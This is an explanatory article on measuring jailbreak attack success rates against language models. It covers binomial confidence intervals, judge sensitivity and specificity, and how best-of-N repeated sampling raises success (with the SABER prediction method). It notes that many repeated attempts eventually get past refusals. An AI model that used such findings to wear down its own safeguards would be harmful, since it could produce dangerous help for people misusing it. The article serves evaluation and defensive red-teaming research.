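# Confidence intervals for attack success rates, and agreement between the judges that score them

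## What is an attack success rate, and what does its error bar mean?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building weapons. Red teaming tests whether those refusals hold against someone trying to defeat them, and a jailbreak is an input that defeats them. Much red teaming only looks for examples, since a single harmful answer proves that a weakness exists. Testers who want to know how big the weakness is, or whether a new version of a system has less of it, have to count how often attacks succeed. They usually publish the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which a judge decided that the attack obtained a harmful answer.

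### The parts of the rate

An attack success rate depends on four choices. Testers choose a set of requests, each for one harmful task, and how many attempts each request gets, where an attempt is one response from the system. They choose a judge to label each response a success or a failure of the attack. The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. Finally, they choose a rule for combining the labels into one fraction.

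A common rule counts a request as a success if any of its responses passes the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of the } K_i \text{ responses to request } i \text{ passes}\right]$$

where n is the number of requests, K_i is the number of attempts on request i, and the bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

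Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" suggests a fraction of attacks, while the usual calculation gives a fraction of attack goals, that is, of requests. The difference can be large. Suppose testers try 50 requests five times each, the judge passes 30 of the 250 responses, and those 30 belong to 20 different requests. Then 12% of the responses succeeded, but the ASR under the rule above is 40%. A rule that looked only at the first response to each request would probably give something near 12%. Because the same logs can produce such different rates, a reader who does not know the rule cannot interpret the number. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the code they release.

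The statistics are easiest to see when each request gets only one attempt. The judge's label is then the result, and the rule isn't needed.

### The binomial model and the standard error

The standard model of chance in such a rate is the binomial model: n independent trials, each with the same probability p of success. The probability of exactly k successes is then

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

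A single trial, worth 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. Variances of independent trials add up, so the count of successes has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², and the square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and p:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

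Testers don't know p, so they use the observed rate instead. If an attack succeeds on 20 of 50 requests, the rate is 40% and its standard error is 6.9 percentage points. If it succeeds on 400 of 1,000, the rate is also 40%, but the standard error is 1.5 points. Twenty times as many requests make the estimate only about four and a half times as precise, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. The standard error is largest when the rate is 50%, where it is 7.1 points at n = 50 and 1.6 points at n = 1,000.

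The model does not need every request to have the same probability of success, provided the requests are drawn at random from a larger population. A system may refuse some requests every time and answer others nearly every time, but a request drawn at random still succeeds with a probability equal to the population's average, which is p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this assumption about evaluation questions in general, treating them as a sample from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". The model fails when requests are dependent, as when several are near-copies of each other.

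How reasonable it is to treat test items as a random draw depends on how they were chosen. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their items. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets, and a further 27.0% took some of their items that way. For test sets like these, the population behind p is largely the analyst's assumption, and the standard error is only as reliable as that assumption.

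### Intervals, tests and the bootstrap

A confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value a stated percentage of the time, usually 95%. The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives roughly 26% to 54% for 20 successes in 50 and 37% to 43% for 400 in 1,000. Other methods work better when the rate is near 0% or 100%. The 95% describes the procedure, since any one range, such as 26% to 54%, either contains the true value or doesn't.

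Coverage is how often the intervals from a method contain the true value, and it can differ from the method's stated confidence level. It can be calculated under the binomial model. With a true rate of 40% and 50 requests, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate in about 94% of samples. With a true rate of 2%, coverage falls to about 64%. More than a third of those samples contain no successes, and the formula then gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which misses the true rate.

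A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose a developer claims that an attack works on 25% of requests, and outside testers find that it works on 20 of 50. If the claim were right, the probability of 20 or more successes would be 0.014, which is the one-sided p-value. This is not the probability that the developer is right. Calculating that would require further assumptions about how plausible the claim was before the test.

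Testers commonly report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. Reporting a difference where none exists is a type I error. At that threshold, a team that ran 100 separate comparisons of a system with an exact copy of itself should expect to report about five differences. Statisticians also call a type I error a false positive, but in work with judges that term is better kept for a harmless response that a judge labels as a success.

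The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data. From the 50 outcomes above (20 successes, 30 failures), a computer draws 50 with replacement, so some requests may appear twice and others not at all, and calculates the success rate. It might get 44% the first time and 36% the next. After thousands of rounds, the spread of these rates serves as the standard error, and the middle 95% of them as an interval. In this simple case the spread is about 6.9 points, the same as the formula gives, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), most of the bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage at small sample sizes, even at around 50 items.

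### Three sources of doubt

An observed ASR can be off because the testers happened to pick unusually easy or hard requests, the system happened to answer differently this time, or the judge made mistakes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) finds the same three sources of error in the disclaimers of safety benchmarks, under the names data sampling uncertainty, model instability and evaluator uncertainty. The ordinary confidence interval treats these three errors very differently.

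Miller's framework separates the first two exactly. Write x for the probability that the attack succeeds on a given request. With one attempt per request, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{n}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of requests and the second from the randomness of the answers. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6, which add up to the 1/4 that the binomial formula gives at p = 0.5. In this example, two thirds of the variance comes from the system responding differently to the same request. That share can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how x is distributed. If every request either always succeeds or always fails, the second term is zero and all the uncertainty comes from which requests the testers chose.

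Whether the first term belongs in the error bar depends on what the rate is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two targets. As the trade outlet Executive Gov summarises them, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar ones. With Miller's even spread and 50 requests, the standard error is 7.1 points for the broader population and 5.8 points for those 50 requests alone, where only the answers can vary. Most readers of a safety evaluation care about requests that nobody has tested yet, so the larger standard error is normally the relevant one.

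Some reports state which kind of error bar they give. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that curate knowledge about fruit-fly genes, warns that the intervals on its scores reflect the sampled set of genes and should not be read as intervals over repeated runs. Such a note takes one sentence, and an error bar is hard to interpret without it.

The judge is a separate source of error. Its sensitivity is the share of true successes that it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of true failures that it labels as failures. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a system gives harmful answers to 40 of every 100 requests. The judge labels 36 of the 40 harmful answers as successes, but it also labels 12 of the 60 harmless answers as successes, so the reported rate is 48% instead of 40%.

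The textbook interval around 48% runs from 34% to 62% on 50 requests, which includes the true 40%, but narrows to 45% to 51% on 1,000 requests, which excludes it. The bigger test gives a more precise estimate of how often this judge labels an attack successful, which differs from how often attacks succeed. Correcting for the difference requires information about the judge's mistakes that isn't in the labels.

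Nguyen and colleagues found a case where the choice of judge mattered far more than sampling error. They ran eight attack methods against three open-weight models on the same 50 requests. For one method, a judge that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success reported 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model with a scoring rubric reported 4 (2.7%). Treating the 150 cases as independent trials gives a textbook interval of about three points either side of each figure. That assumption is generous, since the same requests recur on each model, but the two figures are 93 points apart. Part of the gap may come from how each procedure chose among several responses to a request. But when the researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only restated the request in English instead of answering it, which a search for refusal phrases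 cannot detect.

An ordinary interval accounts only for the sampling variation that its formula models. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point in terms of measurement theory, which treats sampling variation as a matter of reliability and systematic mismeasurement as a matter of validity. They consider validity the more serious problem for ASRs, and the figures from Nguyen and colleagues support that view, at least where the judge is crude. The interval is still worth reporting, because at n = 50 sampling error alone is large enough to hide a ten-point difference between two systems.

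### How often papers report uncertainty

Arawjo's paper on evalstats, a software package for such analyses, states that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers "report any statistics". The figure comes from Bean and colleagues, who found that 16.0% of the articles "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results" once the responses had scores. Taken literally, "any statistics" is too strong, because an average is also a statistic. Bean and colleagues are not quite consistent either, since a later passage gives the same 16.0% as the share that did any statistical testing.

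Their review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. One main reviewer coded each article, and a second coded a random 46. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 over all the categorical questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This agreement is moderate, so the decimal place in 16.0% means little. The conclusion that most papers compare models without any measure of uncertainty would still hold if the reviewers had miscoded many articles.

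More importantly, the review covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, most of which test capabilities such as reasoning or coding, and it gives no separate figure for studies of attacks. A missing error bar also does not make a result wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that repeats the 16% figure, adds that the figure does not imply that all reported differences are noise. Some gaps between systems are so wide that no sensible interval would change the conclusion.

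The review by Yu and colleagues addresses attack success rates more directly. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they reviewed, 166 (79%) use the proportion of a two-way outcome, such as attack success or failure, as their main or only measure. They say benchmarks usually report a point estimate without a confidence interval, but they do not count the exceptions. They found that 198 benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, typically in a disclaimer. They coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative.

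Cost partly explains why some benchmarks report no error bars. *FlyAOC* lists several influential benchmarks for AI agents that publish point estimates without formal intervals or significance tests, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, and notes how expensive each task is to run. Cost is a good reason not to repeat runs, but a much weaker reason to omit the binomial standard error, which can be calculated from just the rate and the number of requests.

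## How is the confidence interval for one attack success rate computed?

If an attack succeeds on 4 of 50 requests, the observed rate is 8%, and the textbook 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 15.5%. The other standard methods put the lower limit between 2% and 3.5% and the upper limit near 19%. The choice of method matters most at low rates like this, which are common for systems that developers have trained hard to refuse. It hardly matters with 20 successes in 50, where the textbook interval is 26.4% to 53.6% and the main alternative gives 27.6% to 53.8%.

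All the methods below assume a binomial model, with one attempt per request and independent requests. X is the number of successes, n is the number of requests, and p̂ is the observed rate X/n. The value of z is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

### The Wald interval

The textbook interval, usually called the Wald interval, is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

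This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normally distributed. If that approximation holds, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate p in about 95% of samples. In those same samples, the range from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it contains p. The standard error again uses p̂ in place of the unknown p. For 4 successes in 50, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the interval is 0.5% to 15.5%.

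That substitution causes most of the trouble. A sample that happens to contain few successes makes both the estimate and its standard error too small, so the interval is too narrow just when it should be wide. With 3 successes in 50, the formula gives −0.6% to 12.6%, and with none it gives the zero-width interval described earlier. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the lower limit is negative whenever the observed rate is below 1/(1 + n/z²), which is 7.1% for 50 requests. The paper also reports both defects in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

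The Wald interval's coverage can also change sharply with a small change in the true rate, because the number of successes has to be a whole number. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage for many combinations of n and p. With 100 requests, the 95% interval covers a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of samples, but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. Samples with exactly 6 successes, about 4% of the total, give an upper limit of 10.65%, so their intervals include 10.6% but not 10.7%.

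A larger sample does not reliably fix this. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rises to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592, because a single success no longer gives an upper limit above 0.5%. Textbooks often say that the Wald interval is safe if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or 10. Testers can't check that condition without knowing p, and meeting it doesn't ensure good coverage. With p = 50% and n = 40, both products equal 20, yet coverage is 91.9%.

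### The Wilson interval

An interval can also be built by testing every possible true rate and keeping those that the data do not reject. The Wald interval comes from a test that measures the gap between p̂ and p in standard errors calculated from p̂. The score test calculates the standard error from the rate under test instead. This makes more sense, since the question is how far the observed rate would typically stray if that rate were true. The interval that results, which Brown and colleagues trace to Edwin Wilson in 1927, contains every p for which

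$$\frac{|\hat p - p|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} \le z.$$

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality in p:

$$(n+z^2)\,p^2 - (2n\hat p + z^2)\,p + n\hat p^2 \le 0.$$

The two roots of the quadratic are the limits of the interval:

$$\frac{X + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

For 4 successes in 50, the quadratic is 53.84p² − 11.84p + 0.32, with roots at 3.2% and 18.8%. If the true rate were 18.8%, the standard error would be 5.5 points, and the observed 8% would lie 1.96 standard errors below it. If the true rate were 3.2%, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and 8% would lie 1.96 standard errors above it. The interval therefore extends further above 8% than below it, whereas the Wald formula uses a standard error of 3.8 points in both directions.

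The Wilson interval is centred on 11.0% here, because the formula in effect adds z²/2 (about 1.92) successes and the same number of failures to the data. This moves the estimate slightly towards 50%, by an amount that shrinks as n grows. Neither limit can fall below 0% or above 100%.

The Wilson interval's coverage can be too low when the true rate is very close to zero. One success in 50 attempts gives a lower limit of 0.35%, so if the true rate is just under 0.35%, the interval misses it whenever the sample contains a success, and coverage falls to about 84%. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower limit for one success with 0.051/n, which is 0.1% here. This flaw is fairly harmless for a safety evaluation because it makes the lower limit too high, while readers mostly want to know how high the rate could be.

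### The Agresti-Coull interval

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull wanted something that students could remember. Their interval adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula:

$$\tilde p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{n+4}}, \qquad \tilde p = \frac{X+2}{n+4}.$$

The 2 is the 1.92 in Wilson's formula, rounded. Four successes in 50 become 6 in 54, which gives an interval of 2.7% to 19.5%.

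Brown and colleagues generalise the method to other confidence levels by adding z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures, and show that the resulting interval always contains the Wilson interval. Because it is wider, its coverage tends to be above the stated level near 0% and 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that it has the greatest expected length of the alternatives they compared. Their 2001 review had recommended it for samples above 40, arguing that people only use methods that are easy to describe. Agresti and Coull replied in a comment printed with the review that they preferred Wilson's interval for practice and their own for teaching. Their preference seems right, since common statistical software now computes the Wilson interval in one line.

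### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does not use the normal approximation at all. Its limits come straight from the binomial distribution. If x is the observed number of successes, the lower limit p_L and the upper limit p_U solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

For 4 successes in 50 attempts, this gives an interval of 2.2% to 19.2%. If the true rate were 19.2%, four or fewer successes would occur in 2.5% of samples, and if it were 2.2%, four or more would occur in 2.5% of samples. Software computes the limits as percentiles of beta distributions, which are defined on the range from 0 to 1. For x successes in n attempts, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

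Many statisticians call this interval "exact", but only the calculation is exact. Coverage is at least 95% for any n and any true rate, and it is usually higher. Because the number of successes must be whole, the probability of missing the true rate on each side can rarely be exactly 2.5%, and the method keeps it from going above that. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user needs coverage that never falls below the stated level.

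### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test, and updates it with the data. The usual neutral choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. The probability of X successes is proportional to p^X(1 − p)^(n−X), and multiplying the prior by this gives the posterior distribution

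$$p \mid X \sim \text{Beta}(1+X,\; 1+n-X).$$

The interval is the middle 95% of the posterior. For four successes in 50 attempts, the posterior is Beta(5, 47) and the interval is 3.3% to 18.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

However, a Bayesian can say that the true rate lies in this range with 95% probability, given the prior and the model. A confidence interval doesn't justify that claim, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that people often read it this way by mistake.

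Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For 4 successes in 50 attempts, it gives an interval of roughly 3% to 18%. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval, and is usually close to the one that the Clopper-Pearson method would give if it counted only half the probability of the observed result towards each tail.

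A developer could also choose a prior that favours low rates, perhaps because earlier versions of the system resisted similar attacks. This gives a narrower interval and may be sensible for internal decisions. But an outside reader would have to accept the prior before accepting the interval, so a neutral prior is better for published results.

### No successes at all

When no attack succeeds, the methods disagree more sharply.

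| Method | 4 successes in 50 | 0 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.5% to 15.5% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 3.2% to 18.8% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Agresti-Coull | 2.7% to 19.5% | 0% to 8.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.2% to 19.2% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.3% to 18.9% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

For zero successes, the Agresti-Coull formula gives a lower limit of −1.3%, which is cut off at 0%. The Bayesian interval starts at 0.05% only because it excludes the lowest 2.5% of the posterior as well as the highest 2.5%. After a test with no successes, an interval that starts at 0% would be more natural.

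When none of 50 requests succeeds, the middle 95% of the posterior from the Jeffreys prior ends at 4.9%, well below the other upper limits. But if the true rate were 5%, 50 requests would still produce no successes 7.7% of the time, so an upper limit of 4.9% would fall below the true rate too often. Brown and colleagues recognise that this limit is too low and propose replacing it with the Clopper-Pearson value of 7.1%.

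A well-known shortcut, the rule of three, gives an upper limit of 3/n, which is 6% for 50 requests. It follows from the probability of seeing no successes, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Without the approximation, p is 5.8% for 50 requests.

The 6% from the rule of three is a one-sided limit. The rule sets only an upper limit, which may be too low in up to 5% of samples. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so its upper limit may be too low in only 2.5% of samples. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the equation gives an upper limit of 7.1%, and the corresponding shortcut is about 3.7/n.

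If the only question is whether the rate could be high, the one-sided limit is appropriate, and 0 successes in 50 requests supports a rate below about 6%. If the result appears in a table next to two-sided intervals for other systems, the upper limit should be the two-sided one, 7.1%. Testers should choose between the two before they see the data. If they normally report two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals but switch to the one-sided limit whenever there are no successes, they lose the guarantee that the interval misses the true rate in at most 5% of samples. With 50 requests and a true rate of 5.9%, this mixed procedure misses in 5.6% of samples.

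### How the intervals perform in simulations

A simulation can measure coverage directly, because the true rate is known. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. They then measured the coverage of each kind of interval. Repeating the experiment five times with new random numbers changed the coverage figures by only about 0.1 percentage points.

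At n = 100, the nominal 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals also covered the true rate less often than they should, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the nominal level even in the small samples.

The good result for the Bayesian interval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior. When the two match, average coverage must equal the stated level. They also ran simulations with mostly high or mostly low true rates, and report that the Bayesian intervals generally covered no worse than the Wald intervals and often better. The result for Wilson's interval doesn't depend on a prior.

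Arawjo ran a similar comparison for the evalstats package with 12 fixed rates between 2% and 98%, sample sizes up to 100 and 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination. The results for two-way outcomes, again for nominal 95% intervals, were:

| Interval | Mean coverage | Worst-case coverage | Mean width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
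| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |
| t interval | 83.7% | 16.6% | 20.5 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |

The worst case is the lowest coverage for any single combination of rate and sample size. The t interval is the Wald interval with a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96 in small samples. The larger multiplier doesn't help when the standard error is zero. The bootstrap doesn't help either, since resampling fifty failures can only produce fifty failures. This probably explains why all three methods have the same very low worst-case coverage. For example, at a true rate of 2%, a test with 10 requests finds no successes 82% of the time, and all three methods then give an interval of zero width.

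Wald coverage at n = 100 averaged 91.3% over Arawjo's rates, compared with the 92.5% of Bowyer and colleagues. The difference is unsurprising, because seven of Arawjo's 12 rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, where the Wald interval does worst. Both averages depend on the true rates included, and neither applies to a system that resists nearly every attack. For a true rate of 2% and 100 requests, the binomial formula gives a Wald coverage of about 87%.

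Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated each full benchmark's average as the true value. Most of these benchmarks test capabilities, not resistance to attacks. The Wilson intervals covered the average 95.8% of the time and the Wald intervals 90.6%, although the Wilson intervals were only about 2% wider. These results leave little reason to publish a Wald interval for a single rate. The Jeffreys interval performed about as well as Wilson's, but Arawjo recommends Wilson's, mainly to keep the package's methods frequentist.

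### When a guarantee is worth the width

Researchers still disagree about Clopper-Pearson. It was the only interval in the table whose coverage never fell below 95%, but it was on average 10% wider than Wilson's. Matching Wilson's width takes roughly 20% more requests, because width shrinks with the square root of n. Brown and colleagues consider this wasteful, and Bowyer and colleagues also find Clopper-Pearson too wide and prefer Wilson's.

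Arawjo's results suggest that the waste from Clopper-Pearson's extra width is modest. The study also reports an interval score, which is the width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which an interval misses the true rate. Lower scores are better. Wilson's interval scored 0.244 and Clopper-Pearson's 0.248, so by this measure Clopper-Pearson's rarer and smaller misses nearly offset its extra width.

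Which interval to use depends on the claim. If a paper describes how well an attack works, coverage that is sometimes 93% and sometimes 97% does no harm, and Wilson's shorter interval is the better choice. But if a developer has to show that an attack succeeds on fewer than 5% of requests before releasing a system, the decision depends on the upper limit, and a limit that is too low is much worse than one that is too high.

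In that case the approximation can pass a system that should fail. The one-sided Wilson limit uses z = 1.645, and with no successes it drops below 5% at 52 requests. But a system with a true rate of exactly 5% has a 6.9% chance of producing no successes in 52 requests, so it passes more often than the intended 5%. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit requires 59 requests and passes such a system 4.8% of the time, which makes the seven extra requests worthwhile.

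With no successes, the number of requests needed to certify a rate below a limit L at 95% confidence is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-L)}.$$

This gives 59 requests for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Allowing one success raises the first two figures to 93 and 473.

Testers must fix the plan in advance. Suppose they run 59 requests, see one success, and then add 34 more in the hope of passing under the rule for 93. A system with a true rate of 5% would pass this two-stage test about 7.5% of the time, even though each rule is valid on its own. The guarantee also rests on the binomial model, which doesn't account for near-copies of a request or mistakes by the judge.

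For certification, Brown and colleagues also mention other exact methods that keep the same minimum coverage as Clopper-Pearson with better intervals. Clopper-Pearson's advantages are that standard software includes it and anyone can check the calculation.

### How many requests are needed

For planning, the Wald formula is accurate enough unless the expected rate is close to 0% or 100%. If testers want an interval of plus or minus w, they can solve for n:

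$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}.$$

They have to guess p from a pilot test or earlier results. If they have no idea, they can use 50%, which gives the largest n.

| Expected rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 865 |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests. The table applies to a single rate, and detecting a difference between two systems requires a separate calculation that depends on whether both received the same requests.

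The formula gives too few requests when the rate is low. At an expected rate of 2%, it gives 189 requests for ±2 points, but a Wilson interval of that width takes about 223. An interval of ±2 points is also not very informative at that rate, since the true rate could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes at least 750 requests. Testers who expect almost no successes usually do better to choose an upper limit they would accept and use the certification formula above to plan for it.

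## What if each request is attempted several times, or requests resemble one another?

A model that samples its answers at random may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, so testers often make several attempts. They can then calculate three different success rates from the same logs. Suppose testers allow up to 20 attempts per request and stop at the first success. One request succeeds on the second attempt, another on the tenth, and a third never does. The success rate across all attempts is 6% (2 of 32). The average of the three requests' rates (1/2, 1/10 and 0) is 20%. The ASR at 20 attempts, which is the share of requests that succeeded at least once, is 67% (2 of 3).

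ASR at K is the share of requests on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. The other two rates, the share of all attempts that succeed and the average of the requests' own success rates, both describe single attempts. They are equal if every request gets the same number of attempts, but they differ if testers stop at the first success. Stopping early gives hard requests more attempts than easy ones, which lowers the share of attempts that succeed. It also inflates the requests' own rates, because the record of a successful request always ends on a success. If a request succeeds half the time, its measured rate will average 69% when testers always stop at the first success. Testers who want a single-attempt rate should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance.

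### How ASR at K grows

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, although each attempt is no more effective than before. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the language model judge with a rubric counted 50% of requests as successes and the judge that searched for refusal phrases counted 100%, though some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated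 to the request. If all requests were equally easy, a success rate of 0.7% per attempt would produce the 50%. Finding no successes in 50 single attempts does not rule out a rate that low.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate across attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, independently each time, the measured ASR at 90 attempts will be about 60% even for a system that never gives a harmful answer.

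The formula works for a single request but not for a set of requests that differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on one tenth of the requests and never on the rest. The average is again 1%, but the ASR at 90 attempts is only 10%, because nearly all the vulnerable requests have succeeded by then and no others can. If x is a request's success probability, ASR at K is the average of 1 − (1 − x)^K over all requests. This curve flattens as x rises, so when requests differ in x, ASR at K is always lower than the formula gives for the average x. Converting a single-attempt rate into an ASR at K therefore requires knowing how x varies across requests.

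### Estimating ASR at K from recorded attempts

The direct method is to make K attempts on every request and count the requests where at least one attempt succeeds. Each request then contributes one yes-or-no outcome, so the intervals for a single rate apply, with n as the number of requests.

If testers have recorded m attempts on each request, with m larger than K, they can use all of them. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard unbiased estimator, which they credit to a 2021 paper on code generation. For a request with s successes in m attempts, it is

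$$1-\frac{\binom{m-s}{K}}{\binom{m}{K}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of K recorded attempts that contain no success. Averaging the result over requests gives an estimate of ASR at K. With 5 successes in 100 attempts and K = 10, the estimate for that request is 41.6%. Putting the observed rate of 5% into the earlier formula gives 40.1%. This shortcut is too low on average.

The shortcut does worst when K is much larger than m. A request with a true success rate of 1% produces no successes in 100 attempts 37% of the time. The shortcut then puts the request's chance of success at zero, however large K is, although 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The unbiased estimator avoids this error only because it is undefined when K exceeds m.

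Kazdan and colleagues also show that a request's estimates at different values of K are all computed from the same success count. The points on a curve of ASR against K therefore have correlated errors, so a smooth curve does not show that many independent measurements agree.

### Predicting ASR at 1,000 from 100 attempts

Predicting beyond the recorded attempts requires a model of how requests differ. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER, which assumes that x follows a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests, and that attempts on the same request are independent with a fixed x. The number of successes in m attempts then has a beta-binomial distribution. SABER chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. It treats a request with no successes as evidence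 that its x is low, but not that it is zero.

Under this model, the expected share of requests without a success after K attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-x)^K\right]=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+K)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function. For large K this share shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), so a measured ASR at m attempts leads to the prediction

$$\text{ASR}_K \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

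In one test against GPT-4.1-mini, α was 0.16. An ASR of 63% at 100 attempts would leave 37% of requests without a success. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by 0.1^0.16, or 0.69, which leaves 26%, for a predicted ASR of 74%. Feng and colleagues measured an ASR of 75% at 1,000 attempts.

A small α means that many requests have success probabilities near zero, so extra attempts add successes slowly. One passage in the paper states this backwards. The ranking of attacks can therefore change as K grows. The attack in this example had a fitted average success rate of 27% per attempt, against 15% for another attack on the same model. By the 15th attempt the other attack was ahead, and it reached 93% at 1,000 attempts.

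To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They then used 100 randomly chosen attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts. SABER's error averaged 1.66 percentage points across the paper's 12 results, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that uses each request's observed rate. The paper's introduction instead gives 1.25 for SABER.

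This accuracy applies to predictions for the same 159 requests. When SABER was given only 40 of them, its average error rose to 2.9 points. The paper's confidence interval is also narrower than most readers would want, because it accounts for uncertainty in α but not in the measured ASR at 100 attempts. For a rate of 63% on 159 requests, the standard error from the choice of requests alone is 3.8 points.

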